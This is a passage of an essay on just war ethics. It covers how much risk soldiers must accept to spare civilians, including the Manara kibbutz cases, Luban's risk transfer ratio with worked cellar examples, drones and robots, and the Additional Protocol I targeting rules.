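Margalit and Walzer's main reply is a set of four imaginary cases, which Luban restates. In each, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, captures the Israeli kibbutz of Manara, and the Israeli army has to take it back. In the first case the hostages are Israeli citizens, and in the second they are American Jews who came to show support for Israel. In the third the Americans came to protest against Israeli policy. In the fourth the residents escaped in time, and Hezbollah has brought in villagers from southern Lebanon to use as human shields.

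Most people will agree that soldiers should accept some danger to avoid killing the Israeli hostages in the first case. The second case changes only the hostages' citizenship, and it seems wrong for the soldiers to take less care because of that. The third changes only their opinions, which should not matter to an army. In the fourth, the hostages are Lebanese, but they are foreigners just as the protesters in the third were. Margalit and Walzer conclude that the soldiers must take the same risks in all four cases. Basman (2009), in *Basman on Walzer, Margalit, Yadlin and Kasher*, quotes the limit they draw from this, which is that Israel may accept no more collateral damage in the other cases than it would if its own captured citizens were in danger.

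Kasher and Yadlin called the cases a straw man. They argued that Israel controls Manara because it is in Israel, so all four groups belong near the top of their list and the operation should be police work, with no legitimate collateral damage. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army in control of a place doesn't have to fight its way in. They said Israel had legal jurisdiction over Manara, but Hezbollah controlled it. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer had the better argument on this point.

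In 2016 Kasher and Yadlin offered a better definition. They wrote that effective control depends on a state's ability to impose its will, even by fighting, so a state can have it before the battle is won. That would cover Manara, but an army strong enough to retake Manara may also be strong enough to take a district of Gaza, and they insist that Israel has no effective control of Gaza even during large operations there. The remaining difference is that Israel had established authority in Manara and not in Gaza. This is very close to the legal jurisdiction that Margalit and Walzer had dismissed as irrelevant, and it's not obvious why a family's claim to be spared should depend on it.

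They also accused Margalit and Walzer of abolishing double effect. They argued that a state never accepts collateral damage when it solves problems at home, so a state that treated every foreign civilian as a citizen could never accept any. But Margalit and Walzer don't rule out all collateral damage. They assume that recapturing Manara might kill some of the hostages, and they want the same limit on those deaths whoever the hostages are. In August 2009 they called their position demanding but not absolutist, and added that the Israeli army's official view seemed closer to theirs than to Kasher and Yadlin's.

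One objection to the doctrine fails. Margalit and Walzer asked why soldiers shouldn't use enemy civilians as shields if soldiers' lives really come first. Basman rightly calls this hyperbole. Kasher and Yadlin's principles forbid forcing bystanders to act as shields, and someone can consistently rank soldiers first when harm is a side effect while refusing to let them use anyone as a means.

The kibbutz cases have their own weakness, because when the hostages are Israelis, the army is there partly to rescue them, and people may be willing to risk soldiers for that reason. Margalit and Walzer themselves say that a state can risk its soldiers to rescue its citizens, as Israel did at Entebbe in 1976, without owing the same to foreigners. So the risk that seems right for soldiers to take for Israeli hostages may reflect both a duty to rescue and a duty not to kill, and only the duty not to kill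 also applies to the Lebanese villagers.

### The mother's errand

McMahan also objects to the doctrine, arguing that even if a state has special duties to its soldiers, its duty to protect them can't expand what they may do to other people. He imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if he has to harm bystanders. He could hardly justify the harm to its victims by saying that it helped his mother do her duty. She can't give him permission to do anything that would be wrong for him to do if he were an orphan.

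Defending a country is more serious than running an errand, and a serious purpose can justify some harm. But it can do so whoever carries it out, and the mother's affection still adds nothing to the justification.

A harder objection is that states do seem to create permissions, since soldiers normally may not go to war until their government authorises it. McMahan replies that the government only passes on a permission that comes from the justice of the war. If the enemy had captured the capital and cut the government off, the soldiers could fight without its authorisation.

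He also points out an odd consequence. If the permission to put soldiers first comes from a state's duty to its citizens, Israeli soldiers with a just cause can have it, but Palestinian fighters cannot, however just their cause, because they have no state with a duty to protect them.

Kasher and Yadlin may instead mean that a state can't demand that a citizen give up his life for a foreigner. McMahan thinks this counts against their conclusion. If a country can avoid defeat only by asking more of its soldiers than it has a right to ask, or by inflicting more harm on foreign civilians than would otherwise be permissible, he argues, then it has no permissible way to avoid defeat. If the burdens of its defence are too great to force on its own citizens, they are certainly too great to force on strangers. This is his strongest reply, because it accepts everything the state owes its soldiers and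 still doesn't permit more harm to civilians.

### Partiality in smaller doses

Someone could reject Kasher and Yadlin's ranking and still think loyalty should count for something. The philosopher Thomas Hurka took this view in 2005. In a passage Luban quotes, he says that ties between citizens justify less partiality than the stronger ties between parents and children, but that common sense still calls for some, especially from governments. The legal scholar Iddo Porat argues similarly, starting from a person's right to take extra risks for her family and asking how far that right extends.

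Under Hurka's claim, a government may give somewhat more weight to its own people than to foreigners. In that passage he rejects only equal weight for the two groups and doesn't say how much more citizens may get. It would take a further argument to show that a soldier may kill several foreigners to lower his own risk.

Luban doubts that common sense always favors compatriots. He admits to feeling a stronger obligation to rebuild New Orleans than Port-au-Prince, and to send American troops to rescue captured Americans than captured Belgians. But if an American and a foreigner rob a bank together, he doesn't think the American should get the shorter sentence, and he would find it creepy if a blood donor wanted his blood to go only to Americans. He also questions the comparison with family, since he knows nothing about nearly all of his fellow citizens and is sure he would dislike many of them.

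Courts and hospitals must be impartial, but an army exists to protect its own side. Porat writes that a soldier's job is to protect only his "co-civilians". Luban replies that "protect" has two meanings here. A soldier has a special duty to protect his own people from the enemy, but he owes everyone protection from his own fire, just as a driver must be as careful of pedestrians abroad as she is at home.

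This distinction fixes the kibbutz argument. The army may go to Manara only because Israelis are there, and it might never have gone to help Lebanese villagers. But once it opens fire, it owes the civilians in the buildings the same care whether they are Israeli or Lebanese.

Luban's view also leaves room for loyalty, because it asks only for an equal minimum of care. Soldiers may still do heroic things for their own people that they would not do for others. An army could try to exploit this by calling nearly all the care it takes around its own civilians heroic. But Luban points out that no army would flatten a building full of its own people from a distance to keep its soldiers safe, which suggests that the minimum nearly always requires more care than that.

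Kasher and Yadlin would dispute an earlier step in this argument. In 2005 they argued that letting citizens die when the state can and should protect them is tantamount to killing them. If so, it matters little whose fire does the harm. McMahan objects that they assume the answer by saying "should", because the two sides disagree about whether a state should protect its citizens by killing other innocent people.

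The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti makes a more respectable argument from effective control. In a 2006 article that McMahan quotes, he notes that human rights treaties oblige a state to respect and ensure the rights of people within its jurisdiction, which has come to include areas under its effective control but no others. Because armies have only limited power over enemy territory and share that power with others, he describes their duties to enemy civilians as "attenuated". He adds that the safety of the attacking force may be part of its military goals. Unlike under a ranking, an army still has a real duty to enemy civilians on this view, but it can weigh its soldiers' safety against that duty.

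Limited power plausibly weakens a duty to provide protection, because an army can't run hospitals or police the streets in a town the enemy holds. But it does control where its own shells land, and as Margalit and Walzer put it in The New York Review of Books, the risks an army imposes "are always under our control". McMahan complains that Benvenisti, like Avineri, sometimes confuses protecting enemy civilians with not killing them. Luban thinks that anyone who values a soldier both as a human being and as a military asset counts him twice and everyone else once.

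Soldiers' advantages are a reason against putting them first. Luban credits Seth Lazar with the insight that the systematic advantages of trained armies matter to the immunity of civilians. Someone who accepts Hurka's partiality could still conclude that soldiers should go to the door, if armour and medics make the extra danger to them small compared with the danger a bombardment would pose to the people inside. Whether it is that small is a factual question, and the answer will vary from street to street with hazards such as the mines and tunnels Kasher and Yadlin list.

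### People who stand to gain

Margalit and Walzer think the care soldiers owe a person depends only on whether she is a combatant. McMahan agrees with most of their conclusions but thinks differences among civilians can also matter, such as whether they stand to gain from the operation that endangers them.

He calls someone an expected beneficiary of an operation if it lowers her overall risk of harm, counting the danger the operation creates. Other benefits, even a lot of money from the soldiers, don't make her a beneficiary in this sense.

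In a second version of McMahan's case of the hundred prisoners, half of whom a government is about to kill, the army can choose whom to endanger. One attack will kill five of the prisoners as a side effect, and the other will kill five neutral civilians. The first attack still leaves every prisoner much safer than no attack would, while the second saves all the prisoners by killing five people who had been in no danger. McMahan thinks the army should choose the first, because people should bear the unavoidable risks of their own rescue before anyone shifts those risks to strangers.

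The same point holds in a case with lower stakes and no probabilities. A man will lose a limb to a villain's attack unless a defender breaks either the man's arm or a bystander's. The man is better off with a broken arm than a lost limb, so he has no complaint if the defender breaks his. The bystander would be harmed without any benefit, and somebody would owe her compensation.

People in need of rescue have usually suffered a great deal already, so it may seem unfair to expose them to more harm. McMahan sees some truth in this but would let an army shift the danger to bystanders only if that greatly reduced the total expected harm. A man who has just been beaten can't justify breaking a stranger's arm by saying that he has already suffered enough.

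Whether a civilian benefits from a war can also change as the war goes on. On the first day, a villager may be safer with the war than without it, but in the sixth week the plan may require an attack on her street. By then she has nothing to gain from the attack and may be nearly certain to die in it. McMahan replies that a strategy can only work as a whole, and that she had reason to want this one at the start, knowing she might be unlucky. That is a fair answer if a planner identifies the beneficiaries only once. Software that recalculated everyone's prospects before each strike would classify people quite differently, because many early beneficiaries would have become bystanders or victims.

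The theory has consequences that will surprise anyone who expects loyalty to win. In a war of self-defence an army's own civilians are the beneficiaries, while neutral civilians are bystanders. If every way of stopping an attack would kill either a few of its own civilians or the same number of neutral ones, McMahan says the army should choose the way that kills its own. This almost reverses the order of priorities that Kasher and Yadlin proposed. (It doesn't let soldiers put themselves ahead of their own civilians, because they benefit from the defence too.)

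McMahan's theory has a more awkward implication for Kosovo. If NATO could have chosen between killing some of the Albanian civilians it was defending and killing an equal number of Serbs, the theory would favour killing the Albanians. McMahan admits that this seems wrong, and suggests the reason is that many Serbian civilians were complicit in the persecution. If the Serbs were replaced with Greeks or Bulgarians, he says, it may seem wrong to make them die for the Albanians. Readers who still hesitate are probably moved by what the Albanians had already suffered, to which his theory gives less weight.

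Kasher and Yadlin also consider whether an army is fighting to help the civilians it endangers, but they draw the opposite conclusion to McMahan's. They say American forces in Afghanistan were supposed to be protecting the Afghan population, whereas Israel did not fight in Gaza for the sake of its residents, so rules suited to Afghanistan need not suit Gaza. On their view, an army may have to do more for people it came to help. McMahan thinks the army is permitted, within limits, to expose those people to more risk, though he also thinks soldiers must take special care not to kill them. An engineer who added a field for "population this operation is meant to help" would still have to decide whether it should raise or lower the acceptable risk.

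### Just causes and liable civilians

McMahan also thinks it matters who is in the right, because only a just aim, such as stopping a massacre, can sometimes outweigh unintended harm to innocent people. Soldiers fighting for an unjust cause are therefore not morally permitted to kill civilians even as a side effect, however careful they are. Margalit and Walzer, who apply the same rules to both sides, would permit it within limits.

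Some civilians on the unjust side may be liable to harm, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost the right not to suffer it. McMahan has in mind people responsible for significant contributions to an unjust war. They may be liable to pay reparations or live under occupation, and in some cases to suffer harm as a side effect of an attack on a military target. On Margalit and Walzer's view, an academic who helps a government plan its strategy is immune from attack, while an officer with no part in the war is a legitimate target, whereas McMahan thinks each person's liability depends on what they have done.

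Margalit and Walzer fear that judging people this way leads to putting soldiers first. On that view, if only one side has any right to fight, its soldiers are as innocent as its civilians, so it can't ask them to take risks for enemy civilians. McMahan denies that this follows. He argues that innocent soldiers still have their job to do and still may not kill innocent people to save themselves.

He does use liability to explain a common intuition. By his reasoning, soldiers may not save their fellow citizens from an attack if doing so would kill an equal number of innocent enemy civilians as a side effect. He concedes that most people find this very hard to accept. He thinks that if they are right to resist it, the reason must be that some enemy civilians are liable, because nationality alone can't justify the killing.

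Kasher and Yadlin's fifth rank contains a cruder version of the same idea. They count preaching that praises past suicide bombers in general terms as indirect involvement in terrorism, so they rank the preacher below uninvolved neighbours for protection. McMahan requires a significant contribution, which a sermon might not be.

### What a decision aid could know about a civilian

The parties to this argument count different facts, and software could find out some of them much more easily than others.

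| Fact about the civilian | Who counts it, and how | Could a decision aid know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she is a fighter | Everyone; for Margalit and Walzer it settles the care she is owed | As an estimate, with errors |
| Her citizenship | Kasher and Yadlin always rank fellow citizens above soldiers; Hurka allows fellow citizens some preference; Luban allows it only above an equal minimum | Sometimes, from records |
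| Whether the state controls the place | Kasher and Yadlin use it to rank a foreigner above or below soldiers; Benvenisti uses it to weaken the duty to her | If a person enters it, though the parties may dispute it |
| Whose fire endangers her | Luban and McMahan treat harm from the army's own fire as the graver matter | Yes, from the plan of attack |
| Whether she heard a warning and could leave | Kasher and Yadlin think it makes further risk to soldiers excessive | The warning often, her ability to leave seldom |
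| Whether she stands to gain | McMahan lets soldiers shift some risk to her | Only with a forecast of what would happen without the operation |
| Whether the army's cause is just | McMahan makes every permission to harm her depend on it | No |
| Whether her own conduct makes her liable | McMahan thinks it can weaken her claim; Kasher and Yadlin rank the involved lower | Rarely, and not from a camera |

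Asking whether an army's cause is just would be useless in a decision aid, because every army would answer yes. A civilian's liability to be harmed is a more dangerous input, because software can produce a number for it. A system that scores phone contacts can show that a woman often calls a fighter, but she may be his accomplice or his sister, and the calls alone don't show which. A designer who lets such a score lower the care she receives is treating contact with a fighter as grounds for liability, which McMahan's theory does not.

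Testers could use the kibbutz cases to check a planning tool by changing only the hostages' citizenship and seeing whether the order of the plans changes. Margalit and Walzer would want no change, whoever controls the place. Kasher and Yadlin's answer would depend on whether the state controls it. Where it does, they put both citizens and foreigners before the state's soldiers, so changing the hostages' citizenship should not put the air strike first. Where it doesn't, they still put citizens before soldiers but put foreigners after them, so the air strike could move above the infantry if the hostages were foreign. If testers found that pattern, it would show that the software follows Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine.

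## How much risk is enough?

Walzer's "some risk" gives no quantity, and Luban supplies a way to describe one. He compares what civilians lose with what soldiers gain when an army replaces one tactic with another, and calls the result the risk transfer ratio:

$$\text{risk transfer ratio} = \frac{C_{\text{distant}} - C_{\text{close}}}{S_{\text{close}} - S_{\text{distant}}}$$

$C$ is the risk to civilians and $S$ is the risk to soldiers under each tactic. The ratio is the risk that distant fire adds for civilians divided by the risk that it removes from soldiers. For every unit of risk an army takes off its own soldiers, it puts two units on civilians at a ratio of 2 and half a unit at a ratio of one-half.

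The risk transfer ratio is the number of additional civilians killed for each soldier saved by choosing one option over another. Suppose, with invented figures, that an air strike would kill ten civilians and one soldier, while a house-to-house search would kill six civilians and three soldiers. Choosing the strike kills four more civilians and saves two soldiers, so the ratio is 2. It is easy to confuse this with the number of civilians killed per soldier killed, which is ten for the strike and two for the search, but neither of those figures compares the two options.

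Luban doesn't expect officers to calculate this under fire, and he thinks most will keep judging danger in words such as "pretty risky". Armies sometimes have figures, which might include the number of Marines injured per hundred houses they searched in Fallujah in November 2004. Even without figures, he thinks the ratio is worth keeping in mind because it draws attention to the rate at which soldiers trade their own risk for other people's. A soldier who exposes a stranger to near-certain injury to avoid a slight danger to himself seems to treat the stranger's life as worth far less than his own.

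### The cellar in numbers

Luban applies the ratio to Frank Richards, who shouted into French cellars before throwing grenades, using made-up odds. If Germans are inside, they may surrender, freeze or come out shooting, so shouting gives Richards a 50% chance of death or injury. If he throws without shouting, he runs no risk, but any civilians inside are certain to be killed or injured. The civilians' added risk is 1 and Richards's is 0.5, so the ratio is 2 to 1.

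But Richards doesn't know who is inside. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, his risk from shouting falls to 5%. Luban leaves the civilians' risk at 100% and gets a ratio of 20 to 1. He adds that people commonly overestimate small risks because they picture what would happen if the Germans were there and forget how rarely they are.

In this calculation, Luban discounts the soldier's risk by the odds of who is inside but doesn't discount the civilian's, even though a grenade can hurt a civilian only if one is there. If nine cellars in ten hold one civilian each, the civilian risk from throwing first is 0.9, and the ratio of civilian to soldier risk is 0.9 to 0.05, or 18 to 1.

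The difference between 18 and 20 hardly matters, but it grows proportionally as Germans become more common. If $q$ is the share of occupied cellars that hold Germans, discounting both risks gives a ratio of $(1-q)/(0.5q)$, while Luban's method gives $1/(0.5q)$.

| Share of cellars holding Germans | Risk added to one civilian | Risk removed from the soldier | Ratio, both discounted | Ratio, Luban's method |
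|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 20 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 in 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 2.2 |

By Luban's method, the ratio in this example can never fall below 2. A limit of 1 would therefore rule out throwing first even in a village where nearly everyone underground was a German soldier. Luban presumably doesn't want that result, since he mentions such a village himself. Discounting both risks brings the ratio down to 1 when two cellars in three hold Germans, and lower still as that share rises.

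Either the woman's risk and the soldier's should both reflect what Richards knows when he has to decide, or neither should. One could say in Luban's defence that a woman who really is in the cellar faces a 100% risk, whatever the odds were beforehand. That's true, but a soldier who really is facing Germans has a 50% risk.

The number of people at risk also matters. If nine cellars in ten hold Germans and each of the others holds a family of four, throwing first causes 0.4 expected civilian casualties and prevents 0.45 among soldiers, a ratio of about 0.9. With a family of five, the ratio rises above 1. Richards also had another man beside him, and if a shout endangered both of them equally, throwing first would prevent twice as many expected casualties among soldiers. The comparison should therefore be programmed to count expected casualties. A tool that used only the chance that somebody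 gets hurt would give a crowded cellar no more weight than a cellar with one person in it.

It would also be wise to separate deaths from injuries. Luban combines them to keep the example simple, but a soldier shot outside may have a medic nearby, while a family hit by a grenade in a closed cellar probably has no chance of help.

### Why the limit might be 1, or lower

If all lives are worth the same, it seems wrong to put a larger risk on someone else to spare oneself a smaller one. Luban calls this risk egalitarianism. In its simplest form, it forbids soldiers to choose a tactic with a ratio above 1 but allows one with a ratio below 1. A limit of 1 counts a civilian's death and a soldier's death equally, so an army that followed it would always choose the one of the two tactics with fewer expected deaths among soldiers and civilians combined.

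That would be a reasonable rule for an ambulance dispatcher, who has no part in causing the injuries. Soldiers do cause them, and avoiding this is part of their job, so Luban thinks they must accept ratios below 1, "perhaps significantly less than one". McMahan describes the main view in the just war tradition as similar, in that soldiers must, up to a point, accept a greater risk themselves rather than impose a smaller one on civilians. If the highest acceptable ratio were one-quarter, soldiers could fire from a distance only when this removed at least four times as much risk from them as it added to civilians.

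McMahan's contrast between a police officer and a passer-by also applies to Kosovo. Suppose private individuals with no duty to intervene could have saved a great many Albanians either by losing some of their own lives or by killing an equal number of Albanians. He thinks they could permissibly have chosen the second option. The ratio would be 1, with one Albanian killed for each rescuer's life saved, and that would not have been low enough for soldiers with the same two options.

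The limit on risk to civilians can't be zero, however. *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare*, a 2011 essay by an American army ethicist published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes a patrol in Afghanistan that came under heavy fire and was refused artillery because civilians were close by. The sergeant then asked for smoke shells to hide his retreat. Headquarters agreed, but the gunners aimed a kilometre away for fear of injuring someone, and the smoke hid nothing. The essay argues that the smoke should have been put where the patrol needed it, since such shells very rarely hurt anyone. That must be right, because the risk to civilians was tiny and the risk to the patrol was large. A limit strict enough to rule out the smoke would have given soldiers' lives almost no weight.

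This leaves a wide range between zero and 1, and neither Luban nor McMahan derives a figure within it. McMahan's other distinctions suggest that there may not be a single figure. He considers a version of his hundred prisoners in which soldiers can stop the killings with either an attack that kills five prisoners or one in which some soldiers die. Because the prisoners stand to gain so much from the rescue, he thinks it might be fair to choose the first even if fewer than five soldiers would die in the second, which is a ratio above 1. Nothing raises the limit for bystanders, and even for the prisoners, the soldiers' job and the wrong of killing lower it again.

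### A ceiling on the soldier's risk

A ratio of 2 to 1 could describe certain death against a 50% risk of death, or a risk of two in a thousand against one in a thousand. Luban thinks this difference matters a great deal. He regards accepting an even chance of death or injury as heroism, but thinks a 5% chance may not be too much to ask of a soldier if it saves innocent people. Margalit and Walzer likewise say that soldiers don't have to take suicidal risks. So the ratio should be combined with a limit on the absolute risk that an army may demand.

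The ceiling has to cover more than one action. Richards had a whole village to clear. If each shout carried a 5% risk and the risks were independent, his chance of death or injury would pass 50% at the fourteenth cellar and reach 64% by the twentieth. The ratio would be 18 to 1 at every door, and each shout would look acceptable by itself. Rotating the men would spread the danger among them without reducing the total. An army that sets a ceiling per action therefore also needs one for the day or the tour, and a planning tool that checks each task separately would miss the cumulative risk.

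It's also unclear what a soldier may do once he reaches the ceiling on the risk he must accept. Luban says it might be wrong to criticise Richards for throwing without a warning if the odds were really even. On this reading, a soldier who reaches the ceiling may endanger whoever is in the cellar. But McMahan replies to Kasher and Yadlin that burdens too heavy to force on an army's own citizens are also too heavy to force on strangers, which implies that Richards should then leave the cellar alone. McMahan seems to have the better case, because the limit on what the army may ask of Richards comes from his relation to the army, and the family in the cellar has no part in that relation.

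Leaving the cellar alone also puts the mission at risk, which the ratio omits. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay argues that commanders can place risk on soldiers, on civilians or on the mission. It holds that traditional military ethics ranks soldiers' safety last, and that this becomes absurd in wars where success depends on the population's support. A commander who shifts risk to civilians in such a war also endangers the mission, so he can place the risk only on his own soldiers.

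The essay's second case suggests an alternative to choosing between soldiers and civilians. Marines in Afghanistan saw what looked like insurgents planting roadside bombs near civilians, and had only machine guns and helicopters to stop them. Headquarters refused permission to fire. The essay argues that this was probably correct, but that the Marines shouldn't have had to run convoys along that road until somebody had made it safe. Pausing the convoys would have shifted the risk to the mission for a while. This is a real option, though it may delay supplies that other people need.

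### Soldiers as assets

An officer might accept that all lives have equal worth and still want a higher limit, because the army needs its soldiers alive to win the war. Luban replies that this counts the soldier twice and everyone else once. He is partly right. It is reasonable to count a death's further effects, since a surgeon's death, for example, is bad for her patients as well as for her. The mistake is to count those effects for soldiers but not for civilians.

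Luban makes this point himself in answering an imagined objection that a living soldier will go on to save other lives. The soldier's term of service may end before he fights again, and few soldiers can say they have personally saved anyone. The civilian may be a surgeon, or a mother with eight children who depend on her. Luban would leave out all such guesses, "because it is all make-believe". On the Richards figures, throwing first at 18 to 1 would be justified only if each soldier the army spared went on to save about seventeen other people.

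Luban also thinks the officer has misunderstood what an asset is, because an army can expend its assets to win. If sparing civilians helps the army win, as counterinsurgency doctrine holds, then a commander who thinks of his soldiers only as assets should send them to the door. Civilian deaths can also damage a campaign directly. In *Killing from a Safe Distance*, Olsthoorn (2022) repeats a Pakistani Taliban commander's claim that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. The commander had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but even a fraction of that number would cancel much of the military benefit of keeping a soldier out of danger.

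McMahan's exception for an army that must preserve its soldiers to win a just war is harder to dismiss, because his case differs from Luban's in scale. If sixty defenders are holding a town against attackers who will massacre the inhabitants, losing twenty defenders to clear one street could realistically lose the town. But for a large army with reserves, one more casualty will rarely change the outcome.

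Any extra weight on soldiers' lives depends on the particular force and moment, so a designer couldn't sensibly build it into a system as a constant. A commander who claims that extra weight for his soldiers can ask himself whether he would shell the same street if his own people lived there.

Kasher and Yadlin's idea that a soldier is a citizen in uniform would give soldiers' safety extra weight in a different way, but Luban finds an odd consequence in it. Many armies enlist foreigners or hire contractors. If being citizens allows soldiers to put their own safety before that of enemy civilians, then a foreign mercenary owes those civilians more care than the citizen fighting next to him does.

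### A public that will not bear losses

Governments may also want to protect soldiers because soldiers' deaths will turn voters against a war. Eighteen American soldiers died in Somalia in 1993, and Luban thinks President Clinton clearly would not have intervened in Kosovo six years later if he had needed ground troops. One aim of the Kosovo campaign was to keep military casualties very low. This was reportedly also an aim of Israel's 2008–2009 operation in Gaza, after the 2006 war in Lebanon and the capture of the soldier Gilad Shalit.

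If a democracy can keep fighting only while few of its soldiers die, then low casualties look like a military necessity. This argument builds on a view strategists have held since Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, that an army wins by breaking the enemy's will to fight before its own side's will breaks. Rome refused to negotiate after Hannibal had destroyed its legions, and went on to win. North Vietnam outlasted the American public's support for the war.

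Luban objects to the incentives this argument would create, which he calls intolerable. The less willing a public was to accept casualties, the more enemy civilians its soldiers could kill, and a government would gain freedom of action by telling voters that the war would require no sacrifice from them. It's hard to disagree with him. A planner has no good way to measure the public's tolerance for losses, and every reason to report that it is low. Luban doesn't argue that people who won't accept casualties don't deserve to win. An invaded people could fairly reply that they never wanted the war and are entitled to lose as few lives as possible.

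Public opinion can also be a reason to protect civilians. Walzer observed that modern wars need the support of several civilian populations, including the one at home. Olsthoorn draws on this and says the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan showed that civilian casualties can erode that support. Someone who counts morale as a military advantage would have to subtract the support lost this way.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. McMahan points out that if the law made interveners take every risk needed to minimise harm to the people they came to help, states would intervene less often. The people in danger might then prefer a rule that let soldiers pass some of the risk on to them. Like the argument about Clinton, this one depends on public reluctance, but it is based on the interests of the civilians who would bear the risk. It does not support shifting risk to bystanders, who would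 get nothing in return.

### When no soldier is at the door

McMahan returned to casualty aversion in his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012), observing that remote weapons appeal especially to democratic leaders whose citizens don't want to die for aims that may not be worth it. Olsthoorn sets out what the book's editor, the philosopher Bradley Strawser, calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. The safer means must also be just and must not make the world worse. Since drones protect their crews, Strawser concludes that armies have a duty to use them whenever these conditions hold.

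He regards drones as one more step in the long history of moving fighters away from their enemies. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him on this when suggesting that drones aren't essentially different from weapons people already accept. According to Olsthoorn, many officers agree and see drones as comparable to artillery or high-flying bombers.

The risk transfer ratio, though, changes greatly if a machine can go to the cellar, call out through a loudspeaker and wait. If Germans come out shooting, the machine is at risk instead of soldiers. Because the close option now carries almost no risk for soldiers, shelling the house saves almost none of them, and the ratio's denominator approaches zero. Any added danger to civilians then pushes the ratio above any plausible limit. A commander could no longer justify the shelling as force protection and would have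 to defend it on other grounds, which may include speed.

Luban's rules for close fighting make an exception for unmistakable self-defence, but a machine doesn't need that exception. An army could require it to hold fire until there was no doubt about who was inside, even if the machine was often shot first.

The trade-off returns if the machine is worse than a soldier at telling civilians from enemy soldiers. Suppose that in the village where one cellar in ten holds Germans, the machine mistakes civilians for Germans and attacks in one civilian cellar out of fifty, while a soldier at the door would make no such mistakes. With one civilian in each civilian cellar, sending the machine adds 0.018 to the civilian risk (0.9 × 0.02) and takes 0.05 off the soldier's. The ratio is 0.36, which is within a limit of 1 but above a limit of one-quarter. With four civilians in each, the ratio is 1.44,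 which is above both limits. Strawser's principle doesn't settle how much civilians may suffer for a soldier's safety, because its conditions about justice already depend on the answer.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the main test for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some will. Their test is a useful addition to the ratio because they reject simply adding up deaths. A machine might reduce total deaths and still be unfair if soldiers got all of the benefit and civilians suffered all of the harm from its new mistakes.

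Olsthoorn asks whether Walzer's demand that soldiers accept "costs" still makes sense when a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and send back better pictures. A pilot who flew low in person would show more commitment to the people below, but they would be worse off if he also hit more of them. Olsthoorn suspects that Walzer cares too much about proof of good intentions, and argues that restraint defines a soldier better than courage does. This seems right about civilians' claims. They are owed a lower chance of being killed, and a soldier's danger matters to them only if it lowers that chance.

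However, comparing a drone with a crewed aircraft can be misleading. Olsthoorn accepts the critics' point that states use drones where they would never have sent a pilot, as in the American killings in Pakistan and Yemen. The alternative there was no strike, so every civilian death was one that would not otherwise have happened.

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that soldiers may kill one another, though most of them are guilty of nothing, because each side puts the other at risk. When only one side bears any risk, he argues, that justification no longer holds, and war has to become policing, with different rules about when to shoot. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay illustrates the difference with an incident from the 1992 Los Angeles riots. Police officers and Marines went together to a domestic disturbance, and someone fired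 a shotgun through the door. The officers called "Cover me!" as they got ready to go in, and the Marines fired about 200 rounds into the apartment. Nobody was hurt. According to the essay, this happened because police look for the least force possible, while soldiers look for the most force permissible. Police would also let a violent criminal escape rather than fire into a crowd.

McMahan disagrees with Kahn's premise. He does not think that posing a threat makes a person a legitimate target, so on his view one side's safety can't remove its permission to kill the other side's fighters. A drone crew's safety also doesn't make a whole war riskless, since the drone may be covering infantry who are in great danger. But where no soldier is in danger, Kahn's argument and the ratio lead to similar advice about bystanders. The force has lost one of its main excuses for harming them and should behave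 more like the police.

Kahn wrote before armies had many robots, and the debate is now moving to machines on the ground. Attila Tarjáni, a Hungarian colonel, takes up the paradox again in *A kockázatmentes háború paradoxona* ("The Paradox of Riskless War", 2025). He expects artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and robotics to shape the battlefield decisively. He takes it for granted that they will change the theory of war, and thinks the open question is how.

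Ground robots suit a case like Richards's cellar better than drones do, because they can go where the decision has to be made. But they will be expensive and sometimes scarce, and a commander with two left may be tempted to shell a house instead of risking one at the door. Of the arguments for protecting soldiers, only the argument that they are military assets applies to a machine. Since no life is lost with the robot, that argument has to justify civilian deaths entirely by what the robot would do later.

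## What does the law of war require?

The main text in the law of war is Additional Protocol I, a treaty adopted in 1977 to extend the Geneva Conventions. It sets out what attackers must do for civilians at each stage of an attack, but not how much danger soldiers must accept in doing so. It therefore does not narrow the wide range of risk that moral argument leaves acceptable. The law leaves less room for interpretation on nationality. Luban points out that nothing in the law of war distinguishes between noncombatants by nationality, and he calls it dishonest to read the same words one way for an army's own civilians and another way for the enemy's.

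### The treaty in the order an officer meets it

Suppose a platoon takes fire from a house, and software marks a man at the next window as a probable fighter. Article 50 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one, but it doesn't specify how much doubt. A score of 0.99 leaves less doubt than a score of 0.6, but still some, and a soldier whose screen shows only the word "hostile" can't tell which score the software gave. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against treating the required certainty as one fixed threshold, partly because armies don't work that way. If they are right, software that uses the same strike threshold for every target and situation applies the rule poorly.

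The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". According to the official commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the advantage should be substantial and fairly close at hand. Luban gives the example of an army that shells an apartment building because a mortar fired from its courtyard. The army may weigh the residents' deaths against the value of silencing the mortar, but not against the value of winning the war. The rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian property, so a tool that estimates only deaths omits part of what the officer must weigh.

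Article 57 lists precautions. Planners must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm
- refrain from attacks that they expect to cause excessive harm, and call off an attack if the excess becomes apparent later
- give civilians advance warning of an attack that could harm them, if the situation allows it
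- choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one whose attack should endanger civilians least

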